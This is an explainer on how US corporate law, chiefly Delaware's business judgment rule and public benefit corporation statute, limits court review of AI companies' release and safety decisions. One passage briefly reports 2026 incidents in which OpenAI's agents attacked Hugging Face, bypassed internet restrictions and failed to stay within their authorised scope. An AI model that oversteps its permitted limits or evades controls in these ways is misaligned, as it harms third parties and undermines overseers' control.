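# Judicial Deference to AI Companies' Decisions on Safety and Mission

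## What does a court review when a company's leaders are sued?

The business judgment rule is a doctrine of American corporate law under which courts presume that a company's directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, courts will not re-examine whether the decision was good. Judges developed the rule over nearly two centuries of disputes about banks, railways, mergers and executive pay. It now matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence because much of what they do about safety is legally a business decision that their own leaders make.

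Three kinds of decision matter most for an AI developer. Its leaders choose whether to launch a model now or hold it back for more testing. They decide how much money, staff and computing capacity go to finding and reducing a model's dangers. They also decide how far to put revenue and growth ahead of an announced mission, such as benefiting humanity. A stockholder who thinks the leaders got one of these decisions badly wrong can sue them, but the judge will mostly review how they decided and much less what they chose.

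### Who decides, and for whose benefit

Stockholders own a corporation's shares but do not run it. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document. The directors, acting as a board, have authority over nearly everything else. Officers, led by the chief executive, do the daily work, and the board can dismiss them. The board's broad legal power can be fragile in practice. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that Altman returned within days under a reconstituted board.

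The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs disputes between its leaders and its stockholders, wherever its offices are. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, a for-profit form whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's business took that form in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations as of their annual reports for 2025. Microsoft is an ordinary Washington corporation. xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024, and became part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation, in February 2026. Nevada and Texas have both written versions of the business judgment rule into their statutes, so a court hearing a suit over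 xAI would start from one of those statutes. The discussion below deals mostly with Delaware law because it covers four of the six developers and because the state's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, has produced most of the relevant decisions.

Directors and officers owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages other people's property. The duty of care requires that, before making a decision, they inform themselves of all material information reasonably available. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own.

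Directors of an ordinary corporation do not owe these duties to the public, or even to investors in general. In a 2024 suit against Meta's directors, the plaintiff argued that prudent investors hold shares in many companies, so Meta's board should consider how its conduct affects the rest of their portfolios. Vice Chancellor Laster rejected this theory because directors serve the stockholders of their own firm, as investors in that firm. An ordinary corporation's board can still consider harm to outsiders, but only for its effect on the company's long-term value. It may delay a dangerous product, for example, but it has to give a reason such as the risk that a disaster would ruin the firm.

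### What directors should do, and what a judge will check

Delaware courts distinguish the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when deciding whether to hold them liable. The standard of review is usually much easier to meet. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) explains in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* that the duty of care calls for reasonable care as a standard of conduct, but how careless a director must be to be held liable depends on which of three standards of review applies.

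The business judgment rule is the default standard of review and the most lenient. To get past it, a plaintiff must show that the directors had a personal stake in the decision or answered to someone who did, that they acted in bad faith, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Bad faith includes consciously ignoring a danger, which is the basis of oversight claims. Gross negligence is a demanding standard here; Cook calls it "akin to recklessness". Similarly, according to the State of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, courts intervene only when directors have drastically departed from what a careful fiduciary would do.

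The best-known case of directors who failed even this test is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting after a twenty-minute oral presentation, with no written study of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent because they knew so little when they agreed to the price, whether or not the price was fair. By the same logic, a director who skims a safety report that a careful person would have read may fall short of the standard of conduct and still win in court. A director who approves a launch without asking for any report is more likely to lose.

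A plaintiff with no evidence of conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence can argue only waste, meaning that the decision was so one-sided that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Plaintiffs almost never succeed with this argument. Under the standard that Cook quotes from an earlier case, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". That is hard to show when the decision was to launch a product that earns money.

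Enhanced scrutiny is the middle standard. It applies in a few recurring situations, chiefly when a board sells control of the company or fends off a takeover. Courts look more closely here because the setting can subtly bend the judgment of even independent directors, and because the board is intruding on a choice in which stockholders have rights of their own. The judge examines whether the directors' goal and the path they took were reasonable, and whether the means fit the goal. A plaintiff must plead facts suggesting that the directors acted outside the range of reasonableness. The big difference from the business judgment rule is that honest directors can lose. But judges may not substitute their own views for the directors'. Cook repeats an older warning that "law-trained courts" should not use the test to overturn a good-faith tactical choice that reasonable people could debate.

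Entire fairness is the strictest standard. Courts apply it when the people who made the decision had a conflict of interest that the company did not properly neutralise. Once a plaintiff establishes the conflict, the burden usually moves to the defendants, who must prove that both the process and the price were fair.

Much of any such lawsuit is a fight over which standard applies, because the same decision, on the same facts, can be nearly impossible to challenge successfully under the first and very hard to defend under the third.

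### Why judges hold back

Courts and commentators usually give three reasons for deference. Judges are lawyers with no training in running companies. They see a decision only after it has gone wrong, when the warning signs look much clearer than they did at the time. And companies have to take risks, but directors will not take them if each failure can cost them their savings.

Chancellor William Allen gave the classic statement of the argument about risk in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International* (1996). He argued that protecting directors from liability for honest mistakes is in the stockholders' own economic interest. To illustrate his argument, suppose a project has an even chance of gaining the company $300 million or losing it $100 million. On average it earns $100 million, so stockholders who spread their money over many companies want the board to go ahead. A director who owns a thousandth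 of the shares gains $300,000 if the project works. If it fails and a court can order her to repay the loss, she could owe up to $100 million, so a sensible director would vote no. Allen acknowledged a theoretical exception for "egregious" decisions, but could point to no Delaware case where it had led to a money judgment against a director or officer.

After Citigroup lost money on subprime mortgages, stockholders sued its directors, alleging they had ignored plain signs that the housing market was failing. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) summarises the 2009 ruling, in which Chancellor Chandler saw the suit as an attempt to hold directors liable for decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company". Gibson Dunn (2009) read the opinion as warning that liability for merely "wrong" decisions would cripple boards. Cydney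 Posner, a lawyer at Cooley, explains that, under the cases, a board that used a rational process and considered the material information reasonably available is protected even if a judge later thinks its choice "stupid".

These reasons are not equally strong. Lack of expertise cannot justify the rule alone, since judges and juries regularly decide whether surgeons and engineers were negligent. Hindsight is a problem in those cases too. Only the argument about risk distinguishes corporate directors, and it assumes that losses fall on stockholders who chose to invest, can sell, and hold other shares that limit their overall loss. It does little to justify the rule when losses fall on people who never invested.

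### The course of a derivative suit

When bad management harms a company, the claim belongs to the company. A stockholder can bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company rather than to the stockholder. The case usually goes through several stages, and the defendants can end it at most of them.

A careful plaintiff first asks the company for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a stockholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The stockholder sends a written demand under oath. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. For years, Delaware judges encouraged this step, hoping stockholders would find out whether they had a case before filing one.

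A stockholder who demands company records under Section 220 needs a "credible basis" from which a court can infer possible wrongdoing, which the Delaware Supreme Court calls the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes how that court revived an Amazon stockholder's request in July 2025. The stockholder had relied on lawsuits and investigations over alleged anticompetitive conduct, and the court did not require any of them to have reached a decision on the merits. Press reports can also be enough. In March 2026 a divided court upheld an order against Paramount in a case based partly on news stories. According to *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (A&O Shearman, 2026), the court accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerged only after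 the stockholder made the demand. An official investigation of an AI developer, or a well-sourced article about a rushed launch, could plausibly meet this standard.

In March 2025, Delaware sharply narrowed the records that a stockholder can receive. The statute now lists nine categories of "books and records". The important ones for a safety dispute are board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions. Emails are not on the list. Before the change, a stockholder who showed a need for emails could sometimes get them, as when the Delaware Supreme Court allowed access to officers' emails in a 2022 case against Nvidia. A court can now go beyond the list in two situations. If the company lacks certain basic records, such as board minutes, the court may order their "functional equivalent". Otherwise the stockholder must show a "compelling need"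 and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are necessary and essential.

Courts have only begun to apply the new tests. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc.*, Magistrate Wright (2025) gave a former chief executive nearly everything he asked for, including records not on the list, but the company did not defend the case, so the ruling offers little guidance on contested requests. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes a later post-trial report that defines "compelling need" and deals with extra documents for valuing shares. The limits on records look secure. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the same 2025 act in February 2026. The challengers had not attacked the provisions on records.

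Under the change, if an AI developer's board approved a model's release based on a slide deck, the deck is a default document. A stockholder would have to meet the heavier burden to see the messages in which engineers argued over the test results in the deck. A company that keeps full, tidy minutes therefore gives outsiders a record of its process and gives the judge a reason not to order further documents. The company may also insist that everything it produces count as part of any later complaint, so that a plaintiff cannot quote one alarming line without its context.

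The court next examines the board, because the claim belongs to the company and the directors ordinarily decide whether to pursue it. A stockholder must either ask them to sue or explain why asking would be futile. Most plaintiffs plead futility, since the business judgment rule also protects a board's refusal and asking therefore usually fails. Under the test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2021, in a suit about Facebook's share structure, the judge considers whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. If at least half the directors meet any of these conditions, the suit can go on. The stockholder must support these allegations with particular facts, usually before any discovery, which is why the documents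 matter so much.

The defendants then move to dismiss, often arguing futility and the merits together. The judge accepts the complaint's well-pleaded facts as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, but will not guess at missing facts. *Drakes Landing* is an example. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, needed cash quickly. It accepted a rescue deal from two lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares had objected in writing, and the company never held a vote. Stockholders sued the committee of directors that approved the deal. They conceded that its members were independent and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. When they argued that the committee had never weighed the interests it was supposed to balance, Cook answered that they could have requested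 the records under Section 220 but chose not to. The case ended in July 2026 without a trial.

Exculpation stops many of the care claims that remain. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let corporations add a charter clause that removes directors' personal liability for money damages when they breach the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits, according to the statutory text in Stradley Ronon's *Director and Officer Protections*. Since August 2022 companies have been able to extend it to senior officers, but National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* notes that officers get no such protection in derivative suits and that a court can still issue an injunction. A chief executive who released a model with reckless haste could therefore in theory owe the company damages, while the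 directors who let it happen would not. Those directors, however, usually control whether the company sues. Exculpated claims against them also do not help a stockholder show that asking them to sue would be futile, because such claims create no real likelihood of liability.

Most public companies have such clauses, and according to a legal casebook on the H2O platform, they have drastically reduced the number of care claims and shifted litigation towards loyalty. Because of these clauses, the presumption and the demand rule, a suit over a plain business decision by directors without conflicts of interest will normally end before anyone testifies. Citigroup is typical in that the claims about the bank's enormous mortgage losses failed. Unusually, one count survived, a waste claim over a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive.

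Cases that aren't dismissed move to discovery, where the plaintiff can obtain emails and question witnesses under oath. Many settle at that point. The few that reach trial are decided by a single judge without a jury, and the defendants may still win. Disney's directors, for example, faced a 37-day trial over a severance package worth about $130 million for Michael Ovitz, who had been the company's president for fourteen months. In 2005 Chancellor Chandler found that their conduct fell significantly short of best practice but that none of them was liable.

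## Would a court overrule a release date or a safety budget?

A court would almost certainly not overrule either decision at an ordinary stockholder corporation, as long as the directors had no personal stake in it, broke no law and gave it some real thought. It makes little difference whether a stockholder thinks the company was reckless or too careful. An invented case shows why for both complaints.

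### A launch after two weeks of testing

Suppose a listed Delaware corporation has built a new model and planned eight weeks of safety testing. When a rival announces a launch, the chief executive asks the board to cut the testing to two weeks. The nine directors, all outsiders with no conflict of interest, agree after discussing a slide deck for an hour. The company's charter has the usual exculpation clause, which protects directors from damages for mere carelessness. A month after the company releases the model, criminals use it to break into customers' networks, and refunds, lost contracts and settlements cost the company $2 billion. A stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that the other six weeks of tests would have exposed the weakness.

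She would probably get the board's papers first. An incident on that scale, with the press coverage it would attract, should supply the "credible basis" needed for a records request. But if the deck described the danger, the directors knowingly took a risk, and the business judgment rule is meant to protect that kind of choice. If the deck left the danger out, the directors may have been grossly negligent, but the exculpation clause covers gross negligence.

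To get around the clause, the shareholder needs evidence of bad faith. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the subprime-mortgage case, Chandler repeated the Delaware Supreme Court's examples: a director acts for some purpose other than the company's good, intends to break the law, or deliberately ignores a duty he knows he has. She needs that evidence against at least five of the nine directors individually, since otherwise the board keeps control of the claim. The Citigroup plaintiffs made personal allegations about two directors and accused the rest as a group, and Chandler wrote in a footnote that individual allegations about each director might have changed the outcome.

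Her case would be much stronger if she had a message in which directors admitted that the launch would probably damage the company but backed it to protect the chief executive's reputation, or proof that they knew a statute required the longer tests. A written warning from the head of safety would not be enough on its own, because directors are allowed to consider a warning and disagree with it. If the directors had asked nothing about testing, the publicity would be terrible, but the exculpation clause would probably still protect them from paying damages over a single decision.

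Her claim would therefore probably fail on the motion to dismiss, before any director had to testify. In theory, the chief executive is more exposed because exculpation does not protect him here, but to pursue him she would have to overcome the same nine directors' control over the claim.

### Why a bad outcome proves so little

*Citigroup* is the biggest obstacle to this kind of claim. The stockholders listed warnings that included a sharp rise in foreclosures from 2006, bankruptcies among subprime lenders and large losses at other banks. Chandler answered that these were mostly public signs of a worsening market. He reasoned that directors who knew of them might have made a bad decision, but that this did not show they had consciously disregarded a duty. The bank also had a risk oversight committee, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. Apart from pointing to the bank's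 large losses, the stockholders never explained what was wrong with the committee.

Chandler's main reason is that a judge looking back can hardly ever tell whether a loss came from poor judgment or from a sound decision and bad luck.

In the invented launch, suppose the company's engineers put the chance of a $2 billion incident at 2% after two weeks of testing and 1% after eight. The extra six weeks would then reduce the company's expected loss by $20 million (1% of $2 billion). If the delay would cost $100 million in lost sales, a board that cares only about its stockholders should launch early, and that decision would be correct even if the incident happened.

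Suppose the incident would also do $20 billion of damage to outsiders who never recover anything from the company. If the board counts their losses, the extra testing is worth $220 million, and delay is plainly the better choice. But *Citigroup* does not require the board to count them.

Chandler distinguished business risk from wrongdoing. Directors must have systems that would alert them to fraud or crime inside the company, but he refused to extend that duty to "excessive" risk, because judges would then have to decide in hindsight how much risk was too much. A stockholder in an AI company would reply that a dangerous product is not like a bad investment. That argument has had some success in oversight claims, the suits over ignored dangers, but *Citigroup* itself offers little support for it. The business judgment rule protects even directors with special expertise, so putting an eminent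 computer scientist on the board would not raise the standard for liability, although what that director understood could still be evidence of bad faith.

A safety budget is even harder to challenge than a release date. With a launch, the stockholder can point to a meeting, a vote and an incident that followed. A budget is one choice among hundreds in a year's spending plan, and she would have to show that a different figure would have prevented the loss. She would also have trouble suggesting a workable order, since a judge could hardly tell a company to devote 15% of its computing capacity to safety research without in effect managing it.

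She might instead try to stop the launch. The exculpation clause wouldn't prevent this, since it blocks only claims for money. But to win, she would still have to overcome the business judgment rule, and she would have only days to do it. Outsiders rarely learn that a company has shortened its tests until the model is out, and a records request alone gives the company five business days to reply. Emergency orders are also meant to prevent harm to the company or its stockholders, so a fear that the model will hurt the public would not be enough unless she could show how that would hurt the company.

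### A stockholder who wants the model released

In the reverse case, the same company finishes its eight weeks of tests and finds nothing alarming, but holds the model back for another six months because the directors want more certainty. A rival takes the market, and the company's shares fall by a third. A stockholder sues, claiming that the directors gave away his money to ease their consciences.

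A dispute about baseball comes close to these facts. By 1966 the Chicago Cubs were the only one of the twenty major-league teams without lights at their home ground, so they could not play there at night. They had lost money on baseball operations every year from 1961 to 1965. According to Illinois Courts, William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer who owned two shares, sued to force the company to install lights. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, thought baseball was a daytime sport, worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood, and had admitted that he didn't care whether lights would make the company money.

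The company was a Delaware corporation, and in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) an Illinois appeals court dismissed the case without a trial. The judges suggested business reasons that Wrigley had apparently not given. Fans might stay away from a ballpark in a declining area, and the company had a long-term interest in its property value. They added that they were not calling the decision correct, since that was beyond their "jurisdiction and ability". Shlensky had also failed to allege that lights would bring in more than they cost to run, and the court would not treat a failure to copy the other teams as negligence.

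The AI stockholder has the same problems. He can show that rivals launched sooner and earned money, but not easily that this company would have profited after paying to run the model, support customers and deal with whatever went wrong. The point about other teams also works against the first stockholder, who wanted more tests, because two weeks of testing is not negligent merely because rivals test for eight.

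AI developers made several expensive choices of this kind in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In September it announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI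 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Each of these decisions delayed a product or left expensive staff and equipment with less to do, but each also had an obvious business reason. If a company sells a model that exceeds its instructions, it can expect angry customers, lawsuits and investigations. A judge would only need to find that reason rational, even if the pause cost more than it saved. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors could also point to their duty to balance other interests with those of shareholders, but an ordinary corporation's board would not need that argument.

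### How far directors may favour outsiders

Delaware law lets directors spend stockholders' money on a good cause only as a means of benefiting stockholders, as Cook confirmed in July 2026. Wrigley won although he allegedly cared little about profit, but a few defendants have lost by being too frank about having other aims.

The best-known example is Henry Ford. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Ford, who controlled the company, stopped its usual special dividends. He put the money into new plants and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold every car it made at the old price. The judges in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) estimated that the price cut would cost at least $48 million. The Dodge brothers, who held about a tenth of the shares,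 sued for a dividend.

The company had a respectable business defence. It had cut prices almost every year, sales had grown each time, and the stockholders had become rich. But Ford's testimony left the judges with the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. Kawaguchi quotes the law professor Todd Henderson, who called it "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant in any trial". The Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. But it did not stop Ford's expansion, and observed that judges "are not business experts".

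A similar dispute arose in Delaware over craigslist, the classified-advertising website. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company and gave most of its listings away free. eBay acquired 28.4% of the shares in 2004 and later launched a competing site. The two men responded in 2008 by adopting three measures on the same day. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would make it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. They staggered the directors' elections so that eBay could not choose a director by itself. They also issued new shares on terms that disadvantaged eBay.

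Chandler, who also decided this case, applied a different standard of review to each measure. He upheld the staggered elections under the business judgment rule. He reviewed the share issue for entire fairness, because the two men stood on both sides of it, and the pill under enhanced scrutiny. The court cancelled both, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, which summarises the 2010 ruling.

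The two men said the pill would preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. They offered no serious evidence that the culture made money for stockholders, and they plainly believed that craigslist should not try to maximise profit. Chandler admired the sentiment but thought it did not belong in a for-profit company with an outside investor. Directors of such a company, he wrote, must promote its value for the benefit of stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He would not let them use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected that duty.

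But eBay did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for advertisements, and Chandler did not order it to. He even gave a business reason for the free listings, which attract the users that New York estate agents and some employers pay to reach. He wrote that, under the business judgment rule, a court will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* similarly concludes that a legal duty to maximise stockholder value may leave room for social responsibility and perhaps even for a social mission.

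An ordinary AI company is safer in court if its board records the business reason for a safety decision. If the minutes say that the board delayed a model because an accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and invite harsh regulation, a stockholder has almost no basis for a challenge. If they say that the delay will permanently hurt stockholders and that the directors chose it anyway for humanity's sake, a stockholder can argue bad faith, which includes deliberately pursuing a goal other than the company's interests. Exculpation does not cover bad faith, so a careful board that records such a motive can face more legal risk than a board that releases a model hastily. I expect few boards to make this mistake, because the business reason is usually true.

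Directors may protect outsiders in this way, but stockholders cannot make them do it. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed a suit to make Meta's board consider the company's effect on the whole economy. The plaintiff also argued that because Meta's directors held much of their wealth in Meta shares, their interests conflicted with those of diversified investors. Mark Zuckerberg's stake alone was worth about $67.6 billion. The plaintiff said the directors should therefore have to prove their decisions entirely fair. Had he won, almost any founder of a large AI company could have faced the strictest review for a launch that helped the firm and hurt everyone else. According to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, the company accused the plaintiff of using the case to publicize his theories about how the law should change.

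Laster thought the plaintiff had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning costs that a business imposes on other people. The $20 billion of damage to strangers in the invented launch is an externality. Laster's opinion mentions the usual remedies, such as regulation and taxes, and leaves one open within corporate law, which is to write a different duty into the company's charter. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) welcomes that option and reads the opinion as a caution against expecting one small state's corporate law to achieve social goals. An AI developer could use such a clause to let its stockholders enforce a concern for the public, though the companies that most need one are perhaps the least likely to adopt it.

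### Texas and Nevada

The Texas and Nevada statutes go further than Delaware law in protecting directors and officers.

Texas added Section 21.419 to its Business Organizations Code in May 2025. It applies to corporations whose voting shares trade on a national exchange and to others that opt in through their governing documents. Courts must presume that these corporations' directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law and the company's own rules. To win, a stockholder who overcomes the presumption must also prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

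Gross negligence is not on that list, so the chief executive who rushed the hypothetical launch would not be liable in Texas. As worded, the section bars the whole claim, including any request for an injunction, without the company needing a charter clause. Texas also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that a stockholder or a group acting together must own before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion.

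Nevada's equivalent, Section 78.138 of its Revised Statutes, is older and applies to Nevada corporations whether or not their shares are listed. It contains a similar presumption, and directors and officers owe damages only for a breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, unless the company's articles provide for greater liability. Directors may also consider the interests of employees, customers, the community and society, and need not treat any one group's interests as dominant. The craigslist founders could have defended their aims more easily under Nevada law, though not necessarily their treatment of eBay.

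Among the leading developers, these statutes matter mainly for xAI. Section 21.419 protects the leaders of its Texas parent, SpaceX, if SpaceX has listed voting shares or has opted in. A claim about decisions xAI's own leaders made while it was a separate Nevada company would start from Nevada law. Both states' protections apply equally whether a launch came too soon or too late, but a developer that wanted to cut its testing would have even less to fear from its stockholders in either state than in Delaware.

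## Does public benefit status bring closer review?

Public benefit status changes what directors should consider much more than it changes what judges review. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose this form, so their directors cannot run the company purely for stockholders' gain. But the part of Delaware's statute that imposes this wider duty also gives directors a safe harbor, which treats their duties as fulfilled if they meet conditions that closely resemble the business judgment rule. The first written decision to apply those conditions, *Drakes Landing*, was a dismissal.

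### The duty to balance

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. Under Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's charter purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

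The statute lists the interests of people affected by a company's conduct separately from the public benefit, and the two can conflict. Suppose a new model would speed up the search for medicines but also help criminals break into small firms' networks. The company's conduct would materially affect the owners of those firms, yet a director might honestly think that an early release serves humanity in the long run. The statute doesn't weight or rank the three interests or provide a way to compare them, so two boards could reach opposite decisions about that model and both comply. A charter can be more specific, as with OpenAI's rule that safety takes priority over profit.

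This freedom mainly helps a cautious board. As long as its directors weighed the cost to stockholders, they can record in the minutes that they held back a model for humanity's sake. Giving that reason would be risky at an ordinary corporation.

### The safe harbor

Section 365(b) protects a director who makes a balancing decision if she is informed, if she is disinterested (has no personal stake in the outcome), and if the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is the old test for waste. The law then deems her to have satisfied her duties to the company and its stockholders, whatever a judge thinks of the result. Greco and Guarnera (2026) argue in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the provision works as a "statutory business judgment rule".

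A plaintiff can defeat the business judgment rule by proving bad faith, but Section 365(b) does not list good faith among its conditions. Section 144, Delaware's safe harbor for transactions involving conflicts of interest, does list it. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that Section 365(b) protects an informed, disinterested board even if it acted in bad faith. A court would probably resist that argument if, for example, the board had knowingly broken the law, but no one raised it in *Drakes Landing*. Section 365(b) also covers only directors, so a chief executive who shortened the tests on his own authority would have to rely on the ordinary rule.

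Section 365(c) helps directors whose decisions fall outside the safe harbor. Exculpation does not cover bad faith, so a stockholder has reason to argue that a failure to balance was in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), however, if the director had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, or of the rules on when a company may cover its directors' legal costs. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict unless it would at an ordinary corporation.

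A board that never considered the public could therefore breach its duty without owing damages. Section 365(c) still allows a court to order directors to stop or reconsider a decision, since exculpation covers only money damages. It also allows an AI developer that wants its directors to take balancing seriously to state in its charter that a failure to balance may be bad faith. Directors would then risk having to pay damages themselves, though few boards are likely to propose this.

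### Why members of the public cannot sue

If a business fails after criminals use a new AI model against it, the owner has no claim under Section 365, even though the AI company's board had a duty to weigh her interests. Under Section 365(b), the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her. Section 367 limits suits over balancing to stockholders with a minimum holding, so a charity that campaigns for AI safety can't sue either unless it buys enough shares.

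Only investors can enforce a public benefit company's duty to the public. This limit has a practical justification, since without it a developer whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity would owe a duty to every living person, and people who wanted a model released could sue alongside those who wanted it stopped. But the limit is awkward because investors usually gain when the company neglects that duty. Injured outsiders have to rely on other kinds of law, such as the rules on negligence and defective products.

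### The rescue of MPower

*Drakes Landing* was a dispute about financing, not a product. MPower Financing, a student lender, had promised its creditors that it would hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, but its attempts to sell new shares had failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. On January 20 they offered $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later increased to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in July 2021, had valued a share at $15.50.

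The board approved the terms the next day but remained free to look for a better deal. The two directors whom Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. In February the board appointed three other directors as a special committee to consider the deal. The company's lawyer recommended asking the stockholders to vote on it, and the chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, opened the company's records to other possible investors on March 6, and asked for offers by March 15. Some existing stockholders offered $20 million of their own, and the adviser turned them down.

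The committee approved the funds' deal on March 28. MPower would borrow about $28 million from the funds, which gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new shares, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers. The funds would get their 85% stake by converting their debt.

Holders of nearly 30% of the shares sued that August. They argued mainly that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Its adviser, for example, had not approached Sallie Mae or other major companies in student lending. The shareholders also accused the two funds of aiding and abetting the committee's breach of duty.

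### Does the board have to take the highest price?

The stockholders relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, when the board of an ordinary corporation sells control, it must seek the best price reasonably available, and judges apply enhanced scrutiny to see whether it did so reasonably. Both sides accepted that the MPower deal would transfer control, and that *Revlon* would have governed it at an ordinary corporation. But a board can't seek only the best price while also balancing price against other things.

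Cook answered by separating the standard of conduct from the standard of review. *Revlon*'s instruction to get the best price contradicts Section 365(a), so it does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. But *Revlon* might still justify closer judicial review, because greed and other motives can distort a director's judgment in any sale of control, whatever public benefit the charter names. Cook called this possible test "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and suggested that courts applying it might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether Delaware courts should adopt it.

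Commentators had disagreed about this for years. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook quotes, wrote in 2014 that *Revlon* does not apply to benefit corporations at all. That year, Frederick Alexander and his co-authors suggested that a judge could check whether the directors had acted reasonably to get the most total value out of the sale, but defer to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public.

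The ruling on price would matter most to an AI developer if someone tried to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the buyer's likely conduct against the price. On this reasoning, the board of an AI developer with that status could turn down a high offer from a buyer with a poor safety record.

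Even if a later court adopts "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, the test would do little for a stockholder who objects to a model's release. It is meant for sales of control, and a court would probably not apply it to ordinary business decisions such as a launch date or a safety budget.

### Why the stockholders lost

Much of the weakness in the stockholders' case came from their own concessions. They accepted that the committee members were independent, which settled one condition of the safe harbor. At the final hearing, in April 2026, they also dropped their request for an injunction. That left a claim for damages, and directors have more protection against damages than against any other remedy.

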